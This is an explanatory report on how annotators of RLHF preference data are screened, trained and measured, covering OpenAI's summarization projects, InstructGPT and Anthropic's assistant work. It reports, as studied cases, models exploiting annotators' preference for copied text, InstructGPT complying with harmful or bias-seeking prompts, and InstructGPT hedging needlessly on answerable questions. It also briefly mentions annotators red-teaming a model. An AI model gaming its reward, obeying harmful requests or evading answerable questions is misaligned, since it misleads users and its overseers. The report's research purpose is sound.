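# Onboarding and training of annotators who produce preference data for language models

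## What do annotators of preference data do, and what does onboarding consist of?

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. Developers use them late in training to turn a model that can continue almost any text into an assistant whose answers people find useful. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning from people's feedback instead of from a reward function written by a designer, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert, in his introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives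 this as a core reason why comparisons work so well.

Annotators are paid to make the judgments that become preference data. Papers also call them labelers, raters or contractors, and many of them work through labeling companies such as Scale AI. Onboarding consists of the guidelines, practice, feedback and tests that come between hiring an annotator and counting that person's labels. It could make the labels more accurate, or it could just bring them closer to the choices the researchers would have made.

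### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

In an invented example, a user asks who the first woman to win a Nobel Prize was and what she won it for. Answer A is two graceful paragraphs on Marie Curie, including the claim that she "won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering polonium and radium". Answer B is one clumsy sentence about Curie sharing the 1903 physics prize with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel for research on radiation. B is correct. A confuses that prize with the chemistry prize Curie won in 1911.

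An annotator sees the prompt with both answers and has to pick one. Someone in a hurry, with no instructions, will probably pick answer A because it reads better and nothing in it looks odd.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) publishes the full annotator guidelines for NVIDIA's open collection of more than 40,000 comparisons. Annotators first rate each answer on five scales, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness. They then choose one of six preference levels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justify the choice in a sentence or two. They base it mainly on overall helpfulness, then give correctness more weight than clarity. If one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, they should rate the correct one "much better". Annotators may use a search engine to check facts, but no AI tools.

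Under these rules, an annotator who thinks both Curie answers are correct would mark A as "better", the grade for a correct answer that is significantly clearer than the other. An annotator who searches for a minute and finds the error in A would mark B as "much better". The rule about correctness only helps annotators who find the error. If a reviewer returns the item to an annotator who missed it, with a note that the prize category was wrong, that annotator may check dates and categories next time.

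Another annotator might notice the error and still prefer A, thinking that most readers want a pleasant explanation and will not care about the category. Both annotators end up choosing B, the first because of a fact they had missed and the second because the developers' guidelines rank correctness above style, but the label does not record these reasons.

Projects usually process the labels before adding them to a training set. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. They averaged the three labels for each remaining pair and did not train the reward model on pairs whose average was a tie. Projects that record the strength of a preference on a five- or eight-point scale often discard most of that information. In the eight-point case that Lambert describes, the reward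 model was trained only on the direction of the preference.

A reward model is a model that learns from preference data to predict which output people would prefer. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives the standard formula. For a single comparison it comes to

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

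where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ the answer the annotator rejected, and $r$ the score that the reward model assigns. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.2. It then predicts that people will prefer A with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%. If the annotator chose A, the loss is small, 0.37. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.17, and the training step raises B's score and lowers A's. The developers afterwards tune the language model to produce answers that score well. A careless label on the Curie pair is therefore a small push toward fluent mistakes, and Lambert warns that biases shared by many annotators pass easily into the finished model.

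### The steps of onboarding

Onboarding includes both screening and training. Screening keeps or rejects candidates by their test scores, so it changes who does the labeling. Training, meaning instruction and practice with feedback, is meant to change how a given person labels. Both can raise average accuracy by the same amount. Suppose five candidates label 80% of items correctly and five label 60% correctly, for an average of 70%. If the developer dismisses the weaker five, the average rises to 80%, although nobody has learned anything. If the developer keeps all ten and training raises each person's accuracy by ten percentage points, the average is also 80%.

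When recruiting annotators, Wang and colleagues asked for a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency in the relevant language for non-English tasks.

The **screening test** also affects who becomes an annotator. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, gives one of the fullest public accounts of such a test. The 70 outside applicants rated model answers, corrected flawed ones, wrote better ones and justified their low ratings. The team chose among them by clarity of justification, knowledge of the subject and consistency with "gold-standard" ratings on reference items, whose "correct" labels researchers or trusted annotators had chosen beforehand. A test built on reference items favors candidates who already agree with the researchers, which may or may not mean that they judge well.

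The **guideline walkthrough** is the first teaching step in onboarding. It can be a course, a call or a long document. For the first HelpSteer dataset, a predecessor of NVIDIA's 2025 collection, annotators took a training course and then had to pass preliminary assignments. Some guidelines, such as permission to search the web, help annotators find errors. Others only set a convention. Under NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines, for example, an annotator who considers two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. That rule makes annotators agree on ties without making their judgments more accurate.

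*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) offers limited evidence that annotators follow such guidance. It used a language model to sort the annotators' written justifications and found that only 5.9% mentioned style, which it attributes to the instruction to concentrate on substance. However, there was no comparison group without the instruction, and annotators who know they should ignore style will tend not to cite it, even if it influenced their choices.

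A **practice batch** is a shared set of items that everyone labels before the real work starts. It measures how annotators label, and they learn from the feedback that follows. The PLLuM annotators, about 40% of them project staff, all rated and ranked 100 reference items, then received individual reports and discussed mistakes and edge cases in group debriefings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a multi-country preference dataset, used a shorter batch of ten multi-turn conversations and required a written reason for every choice. An older industry guide, *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020), recommends reference items for this stage because managers can tell annotators at once where they went wrong, but adds that the method suits objective tasks with strictly defined answers. Preferences fit that description badly because,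 as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes, they often have no true label.

A **pass mark** selects annotators after they have been taught. The PLLuM team let only annotators "whose agreement with expert labels met project thresholds" go on to live work. *MultiProSE* (2025), which labeled Arabic texts for sentiment and emotion rather than collecting preference data, held informal meetings on the guidelines and then required candidates to score more than 70% on a 100-text exam. Someone who passes may have learned a lot or may have been good from the start, and telling which would require scores from before and after the teaching, including those of candidates who failed. A pass mark based on the researchers' own labels fits what *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the "extension" model, in which annotators extend the designers' judgment to more items than the designers could label themselves.

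Next, annotators do **live work with hidden reference items**. The developer mixes items with settled labels into the ordinary stream and tracks how each annotator does on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) requires that the answers be certain and that the hidden items look like the rest, because annotators will otherwise treat them differently. A few tens to a hundred are enough. The safest are known-answer items, whose correct label rests on something other than opinion, such as a proof, a program test or a planted error. The Curie pair could serve as one. Some developers may use hidden items only to decide which annotators to remove, but the MultiProSE team also told annotators about each mistake they made on them, so the items served as training too.

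**Continuing feedback** teaches annotators and is the main defense against drift, the gradual change in the standards an annotator applies. In the PLLuM project, senior reviewers spot-checked every batch for problems such as unexplained extreme ratings, similar prompts with contradictory labels, or too many skipped items. They then wrote to the annotator, or changed the guidelines if those were at fault. Lambert describes developers doing the same on a larger scale. In a typical six-week contract, the buyer and vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches. The instructions are still changing while annotators learn them.

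Selection also usually continues during annotation. The *Cultivating Pluralism* team says it relied mainly on extra guidance, yet it removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA and its vendor clarified the guidelines on edge cases during the work, kept only the three most similar of up to five labels, and had at least two people review each annotation. Agreement rose on every scale, but the published figures do not show how much of the rise came from clearer guidelines and how much from dropping outlying labels.

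Few projects go through every step. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the large developers have published, reports that practice ranges from thorough onboarding to minimal instructions. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a case near the minimal end. An unemployed writer receives an offer to evaluate chatbot conversations for the data company Mercor. The onboarding call takes place on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signs the contract, and she works until she has to sleep.

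### How projects measure agreement

Pass marks and quality reports are mostly based on agreement. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators, or an annotator and a researcher, choose the same label. If they choose the same label on 78 of 100 items, the rate is 78%.

Two annotators would sometimes agree by luck. The chance level is how often they would agree if each chose at random but picked the first and second answers as often as they usually do. For example, if one annotator picks the first answer 60% of the time and the other 70%, they would both pick the first answer in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and both pick the second in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so the chance level is 54%.

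Chance-corrected agreement is the share of the possible improvement over luck that the two actually achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the chance level. In the example, $\kappa$ is (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.52. This version is Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When a project shuffles the order of the two answers, annotators should pick each position about half the time. The chance level is then close to 50%, so an agreement rate of 75%, which may sound high, gives a kappa of about 0.5.

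When annotators also record the strength of their preferences, projects often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Under the common quadratic weighting, a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. Wang and colleagues report a very high weighted kappa of 0.89 for their whole collection, computed after removing outlying labels and the pairs with the most disagreement. They credit it to strict recruitment, the removal of weak annotators and that filtering, all of which are forms of selection.

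Labels from annotators at one vendor, Scale AI, clustered around "better", while those from annotators at another, Translated, clustered around a tie. The team suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly, but the Translated annotators also worked on different and possibly easier prompts.

Even high agreement shows only that annotators give the same label. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, distinguishes this from whether the label is valid. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct by a standard independent of the people who trained the annotator. Two annotators who both miss the error about Curie's prize therefore agree, but both are wrong.

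### Human labels beside AI feedback

Much of this work is now done through AI feedback, in which a language model judges the answers and produces the preference label. Based on reports from Meta and Alibaba, Chalkidis found that by 2025 most of the data developers used for this stage of training was model-generated. Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain in their newest documents whether or how they used human-collected data. Lambert, writing in 2026, calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown, and notes that many teams new to the method skip human data altogether. Cost is a large part of the reason. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of which answer pairs are most worth labeling, used a large model as its judge to save money and make the experiments repeatable, but says it does not aim to fully replace human judgment.

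Anthropic still engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. In October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The job is changing, though. According to 凤凰网, chatbots that learned from ratings became good at sounding clever without becoming reliable, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down in detail what good work must contain. Several hundred people on the writer's first Mercor project wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria.

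Where developers still collect direct comparisons from people, they can use those labels to check the cheaper AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) assumes a small set of human labels and a larger set from an AI judge, and defines bias as any difference between the judge's preferences and the human ones. By that definition, if annotators habitually chose the fluent answer about Curie and the AI judge chose the correct one, the AI judge would count as biased.

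## Did closer training of annotators help in OpenAI's first summarization projects?

OpenAI collected preference data on summaries of Reddit posts for two papers, published in 2019 and 2020. In the first project, an outside vendor prepared the annotators, and the researchers disagreed with many of their choices. In the second, the researchers did much of the preparation themselves, and annotators agreed with them far more often. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the researchers' hands-on relationship with the annotators. That is probably part of the reason, but OpenAI also changed the task, the hiring, the interface and the way it counted agreement, and it ran no comparison that would separate the effect of training from the effects of these other changes.

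### 2019: instructions through a vendor

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned a version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage of fiction, either cheerfully or with vivid description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each item, an annotator chose the best of four outputs. Annotators spend most of their time reading the source text, so showing them four outputs per text uses that time better than showing two.

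Scale AI supplied the annotators. The researchers explained what they wanted through short written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves. The instructions for Reddit posts made four points: a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately, and makes sense on its own, and a bad one includes information that is not in the text.

Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators, who labeled a large number of items. Items on which several of them agreed became reference items. Scale mixed these into the work of a larger pool of freelancers, kept a running estimate of each person's reliability, and removed those who did badly. It also occasionally checked labels against a few made by the researchers.

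The researchers' standard therefore reached most annotators indirectly, through the trusted annotators' answers. If the trusted annotators all misunderstood the task in the same way, freelancers had to match that misunderstanding to pass the test. The reference items also became easier to spot over time, because they came from the original GPT-2 while the live items increasingly came from a version changed by further training.

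The researchers checked the labels only afterwards. Scale had sent 5% of all items to five annotators each. Two of the researchers labeled 100 of these items, drawn from two of the tasks, and counted how often any two people had picked the same option.

| How often two people chose the same best option of four | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
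| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| An author and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The margins are two percentage points for pairs of annotators and five for the rows that involve authors. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between authors and annotators, apparently by mistake.)

On the cheerful continuations, annotators agreed with the authors slightly more often than with each other. That would happen if everyone had the same goal and the annotators were just less careful. On the Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other more often than with the authors, which suggests they shared a standard of their own. The margins of error are wide enough that the eight-point gap could be chance, but the trained models' behavior also suggests a separate standard.

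### Why the models copied

After training on 60,000 comparisons, the summarization models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and similar openings.

Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The original GPT-2 copied now and then, its copied summaries were accurate, and annotators rewarded them. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, while a model trained on human-written summaries had done so in 8 and 19.

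Accuracy does not fully explain why annotators preferred copying, though. They preferred the copying model's output to the human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries, for 97% and 89%. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's blog post about the project, reports that the researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspected that annotators in a hurry followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it", since copying can be spotted at a glance.

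One more line in the guidelines might have dealt with copying if annotators were following incomplete instructions, but if they were saving time, OpenAI needed to check their work more closely or give them less reason to hurry.

The researchers blamed data quality, and mainly the speed of collection. They sent annotators outputs from the model during training and typically wanted the labels back in about 30 minutes. Scale had to change its usual quality checks to keep up. By the time it identified a weak annotator, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model, and the researchers often noticed a fall in quality only after a training run had finished. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating a run with better labels.

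Annotators also had no quick way to report a problem. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever annotators liked least. The researchers had told annotators to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They later proposed that any annotator should be able to stop a training run.

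### 2020: the researchers take over the teaching

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on the first project, again used Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, but had annotators compare two summaries instead of four. They defined the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", so agreement with the researchers was by definition the aim of the project. They hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Their procedure had five steps, numbered from zero.

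In Step 0, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for everyone else. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They also say that there is no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and that annotators will learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

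The first step was onboarding. Annotators from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, did paid practice on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI then kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

In step 2, the main labeling work, annotators read each summary before they saw the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knows the post would miss. It also made the 2019 shortcut of only looking for copied sentences less attractive, since annotators still had to write something about each summary. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was.

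The third step was to give annotators feedback. Most comparisons went to a single annotator, but 10–20% of each person's items came from a shared pool. OpenAI used agreement on these items as a rough measure of quality and showed annotators the cases where they had disagreed.

In step 4, the researchers labeled some items themselves to see how often each annotator agreed with them. For each annotator, they also worked out how confident a label had to be for them to expect 80% agreement with their own choices. They used only labels above that confidence threshold when selecting among reward models.

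Throughout the project, annotators could ask questions and argue over difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes called annotators individually to discuss disagreements. They kept good annotators until the end and dismissed the weakest.

To check for drift in annotators' standards, OpenAI included in most batches comparisons between a summary from a fixed model and one written by the Reddit user who posted the text. If annotators had begun to favor one source more often than before, their standards were probably changing. The rate stayed the same, within noise. This check can miss a change that affects both sources equally, such as growing tolerance for vague wording.

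### How close the annotators came

Annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary pairs (standard error two points), and the researchers agreed with each other on 73% (standard error four points). The four-point difference is within sampling error, and because the researchers often disagreed among themselves, agreeing with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. Both figures cover only pairs written by one small model, which received the most labels from the researchers. Across the reward model's training data, estimated agreement between annotators and researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best on the easiest.

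Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, advise caution about that figure, because psychological studies have found that people in groups move toward a common answer that is not necessarily better. The same concern applies to the chat room and the calls.

Annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs. For pairs that enough people had labeled, taking the most common of three labels also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, without any teaching. OpenAI still usually collected one label per pair because it wanted more pairs.

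The pooled labels give the best evidence that the annotators had moved toward the researchers' standard. In 2020, on pairs from the small model, two annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time, a single annotator agreed with a researcher 78% of the time, and a group of three or more agreed with a researcher 84% of the time. In 2019, the Reddit annotators had agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The 2020 pattern is what one would expect if annotators aimed at the researchers' standard but made different mistakes, because pooling cancels individual mistakes but not shared ones.

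The annotators' preference for copied text also seems to have disappeared. A simple rule that picks the summary with more text copied from the post matched the researchers' choices 62% of the time and the annotators' choices 58% of the time, so the annotators favored copied text no more than the researchers did. The finished models also copied less than those of 2019, but that may be because in 2020 OpenAI began the final stage of training from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues did the same in 2019, with labels from the same vendor's annotators, the share of whole sentences copied from Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%.

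### Better agreement did not always make a better reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tried removing the labels of annotators who agreed less often with others, but this did not improve the reward model. Removing labels that annotators had given with low confidence made the reward model worse, because those labels were still useful, though less so than confident ones.

One reason is that discarding labels leaves less data, and doubling the amount of data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. An annotator who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time also still does better than chance. The weakest candidates had already failed the practice stage or lost their jobs, so the experiment compared fairly good annotators with slightly better ones and does not show that screening is useless. Training has the advantage that it can improve a person's labels without reducing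 their number.

The reward model's accuracy was also measured against labels from the same group of annotators. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared this measure with expert opinion. They trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons from the data OpenAI had released. One set contained the comparisons annotators agreed on most, one those they agreed on least, one a range of agreement levels, and one a random sample. The model trained on the range of agreement levels predicted held-out labels best, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst.

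They then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. On factual consistency, the model trained on high-agreement pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the experts, against 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. On relevance, the model trained on the spread did better, at 0.74 against 0.51. That model best predicted what annotators would choose but was a poor guide to whether a summary was faithful to its source. Although the samples were small, the result is a reason not to assume that a reward model that predicts annotators' choices well also judges faithfulness well.

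### The two projects side by side

The raw agreement rates of 38% in 2019 and 77% in 2020 exaggerate the improvement, because people who pick at random agree 25% of the time with the four options used in 2019 and 50% of the time with the two used in 2020. Corrected for chance, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from about 0.17, which is (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), to 0.54, which is (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50).

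| Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher, raw | 38% | 77% |
| Annotator and researcher, chance-corrected | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers, raw | 61% | 73% |
| Two researchers, chance-corrected | 0.48 | 0.46 |

After the correction, the researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 as in 2019. The annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from about a third of that level to slightly above it. Agreement still rises with less favorable figures. If the 46% in the main text of the 2019 paper is right, corrected agreement started at 0.28, and it reached 0.46 using the 73% for the whole 2020 training set.

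Something therefore improved a great deal. Stiennon and colleagues present the high agreement as a result of their procedure, but the procedure contained much more than training, and some of the differences lie in how they measured agreement:

- **Number of options.** Correcting for chance does not remove the extra difficulty of choosing the best of four similar summaries, where two people can agree on the worst pair and still split over the best.
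- **Ties.** In 2020 the researchers left out every pair on which either person had expressed no preference. In 2019 annotators had to choose. Suppose that 15% of pairs dropped out for this reason and that forced choices on them would have matched half the time. Agreement over all pairs would then have been 73% instead of 77%, or 0.46 after the correction.
- **Collection in batches.** OpenAI sent out large batches and trained on them afterwards, which left time to find and correct poor work.
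- **Hiring.** In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the blog post about the second project, the company says that it hired about 80 contractors instead of relying on crowdsourcing sites. It could choose whom to keep.
- **Pay.** Contractors earned an hourly wage however many summaries they evaluated, so rushing brought them no extra money, although they still had to pass the minimum speed.
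- **Interface.** OpenAI built its own labeling website, which included the step of interpreting each summary before reading the post.
- **The summaries.** They came from different and mostly larger models, and were shorter: under 48 tokens (word fragments), against up to 75 in 2019.

Training probably contributed to the rise in agreement. The trouble in 2019 seems to have come partly from a shared misunderstanding of what the researchers wanted, and explaining the researchers' reasons is an obvious way to correct that. Annotators would not learn from higher pay or more time that copying is undesirable. But the papers give no agreement rates from before and after practice, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from training.

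### When the researchers came round to the annotators' view

In 2020, OpenAI asked its newly trained annotators to rate summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles on a seven-point scale. Like the 2019 annotators, they preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary, by 6.23 to 5.54. The copied sentences were longer, but they still scored slightly higher after a rough correction for length.

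This time the researchers examined individual judgments and read the annotators' explanations. In 20 of 143 cases, an annotator had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary. Of those 20 human-written summaries, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in the article. They were probably highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the annotators' ratings were reasonable.

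In 2019 OpenAI had treated the same preference as a sign that annotators were cutting corners. Some may have been, and the later check covered only the most extreme cases, used different annotators, and gave no evidence about the Reddit summaries. But on the news articles, researchers and annotators may have disagreed partly because the researchers had not looked closely enough at their own reference summaries. If OpenAI had trained the 2019 annotators to prefer those summaries, agreement would have risen, but some labels would have become less accurate.

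Hagendorff and Fabi recommend training the experts until they agree with each other well enough to serve as a standard, and only then measuring annotators against them. They also recommend that annotators practice on deliberately tricky summaries, such as wordy or copied ones, get feedback after each, and rate at least ten adequately before the real work starts.

### Feedback from a second annotator

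OpenAI reused and extended the 2020 procedure in its next summarization project, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. It employed many of the same annotators, again by the hour.

A second annotator often reviewed the first one's work in detail, and the first could reply and dispute objections that seemed wrong. In the 2020 practice stage, the researchers had made the corrections, and their choice was the right answer by definition. Discussion between two annotators can catch plain errors, such as a missed plot point, but it is less likely to catch a habit they share.

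The new guidelines also addressed a bias toward longer summaries. In 2020 annotators had tended to prefer them, and the models had learned to write up to the length limit. Controlling for length reduced the share of people who preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones from 70% to 65%. Wu and colleagues told annotators to judge each summary by how well it used its own length, whether that was 100 tokens or 200. They then found that length had no significant effect on judged quality. The instruction may have helped, but the task was also new, so this isn't a clean test.

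For the final evaluation, two annotators read each of 40 recent books, which took more than 12 hours per book on average, and rated the model's summaries. They agreed on which summaries were better nearly 80% of the time. That is higher than the 72% between annotators in the 2020 training data, but it is a poor measure of what the extra feedback achieved, because these annotators were experienced, had read the entire source, and were rating several summaries of a whole book instead of comparing two short texts from one model. Agreement also depended on the material, and fell when the passage summaries that annotators had to work from were less coherent.

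## How were annotators prepared for the first general-purpose assistants?

In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each described how they had trained an assistant on preference data. OpenAI's earlier annotators had judged only summaries, and could argue with the researchers about what makes a good one. An assistant has to answer factual questions, draft emails, write stories and respond to requests that might hurt someone, and no short list of qualities covers all of these tasks.

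The three companies prepared their annotators differently. OpenAI screened candidates by comparing their labels with its researchers' labels, and wrote detailed guidelines. Anthropic asked annotators to choose the more helpful and honest answer and left most other decisions to them. DeepMind set a strict entrance test in one project and split the judgment into small rules in the next.

### OpenAI: a screened team and long guidelines

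For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out its models, and some touched on sensitive subjects, meaning anything that could stir strong negative feelings. OpenAI wanted people who would notice. Its screening test had four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set that the researchers had already labeled, and the researchers measured agreement.
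- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic criteria, and this question helped it assemble a team with wide coverage.

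The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and because the fourth part was subjective, the researchers made the final choice by judgment. The 75% target was high for rankings, since OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with each other on only 73% of summary pairs two years earlier. Three of the four parts also rewarded candidates for matching or pleasing the researchers, so the annotators they chose probably shared much of their outlook before training began.

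OpenAI then onboarded the annotators and gave them detailed written instructions for each task. Its researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and the company kept the team small to make this contact easier. It published no scores from before and after onboarding.

Annotators inferred what the user had wanted, skipping prompts that were too unclear. They rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up, then ranked all four to nine outputs. Ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairs, and to save money OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison. An annotator who misread a prompt could therefore add dozens of misleading pairs, usually with no other annotator's labels to offset them.

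OpenAI rewrote the instructions during the project, sometimes because they were confusing and sometimes because the researchers had changed their minds about what to measure. At first, the researchers asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. In a voluntary survey of annotators who had passed the screening, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions were clear.

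### Helpfulness first or truth first

The most important instruction was probably how to rank helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the final models. The evaluation guidelines allowed one exception. Annotators were to favor a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice.

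Suppose a user asks for a convincing fake doctor's note to get out of work. Output A is a well-written note, and Output B declines and offers to draft an honest request for a day off. An annotator should probably choose A under the training guidelines and B under the evaluation guidelines. Both labels are correct under their own instructions, so an annotator who had learned the first set thoroughly would have to unlearn part of it for the second. The correct label for the Curie pair in the first section wouldn't change in this way, because the category of a Nobel Prize doesn't depend on the guidelines.

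OpenAI's researchers said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They did not train for these first because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. How much a model should refuse depends on where a customer uses it, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

The choice to put helpfulness first seems to have affected the finished model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that perhaps the greatest limitation of InstructGPT was that it usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Labels that put helpfulness first would be expected to have this effect, but another possible explanation is that a model that follows instructions better also follows bad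 ones better.

The researchers had also told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. If the researchers were right, annotators had followed the guideline and the reward model had learned it too broadly. They did not test this by collecting labels without the instruction. They wrote that "more study is needed on the exact effect of different instruction sets", and called for more study of labeling interface design too.

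### The annotators who skipped the screening test

OpenAI also hired a second group of annotators, who produced no training data, to test whether InstructGPT's outputs appealed to people other than the annotators who had trained it. The second group came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test.

The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the unscreened annotators 77.3 ± 1.3%. If screening were the main source of agreement, the screened group should have agreed more often.

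This does not show that screening was useless. OpenAI selected people for agreement with its researchers and for alertness to sensitive content, and neither quality necessarily makes annotators agree with each other. People who notice more possible offenses may even disagree more about borderline ones. The two groups may also have judged different material. Most training comparisons were between outputs of similar models, while the final evaluations included the original GPT-3, and people agree more easily when one answer is plainly worse. It is also unclear how much onboarding the second group received. OpenAI did not report how often that group agreed with the researchers, so it is unknown whether screening brought the first group closer to them.

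A further experiment suggests that the screened annotators shared most of their standards. The researchers split them into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. All five groups had passed the same test and worked from the same guidelines, so their shared standards could have come from selection, instruction, or common sense.

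Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and screened and unscreened annotators favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### Anthropic: annotators decide what "helpful" means

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with Anthropic's model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked one to continue with. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply.

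The researchers told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only replies that were both helpful and honest, but otherwise let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

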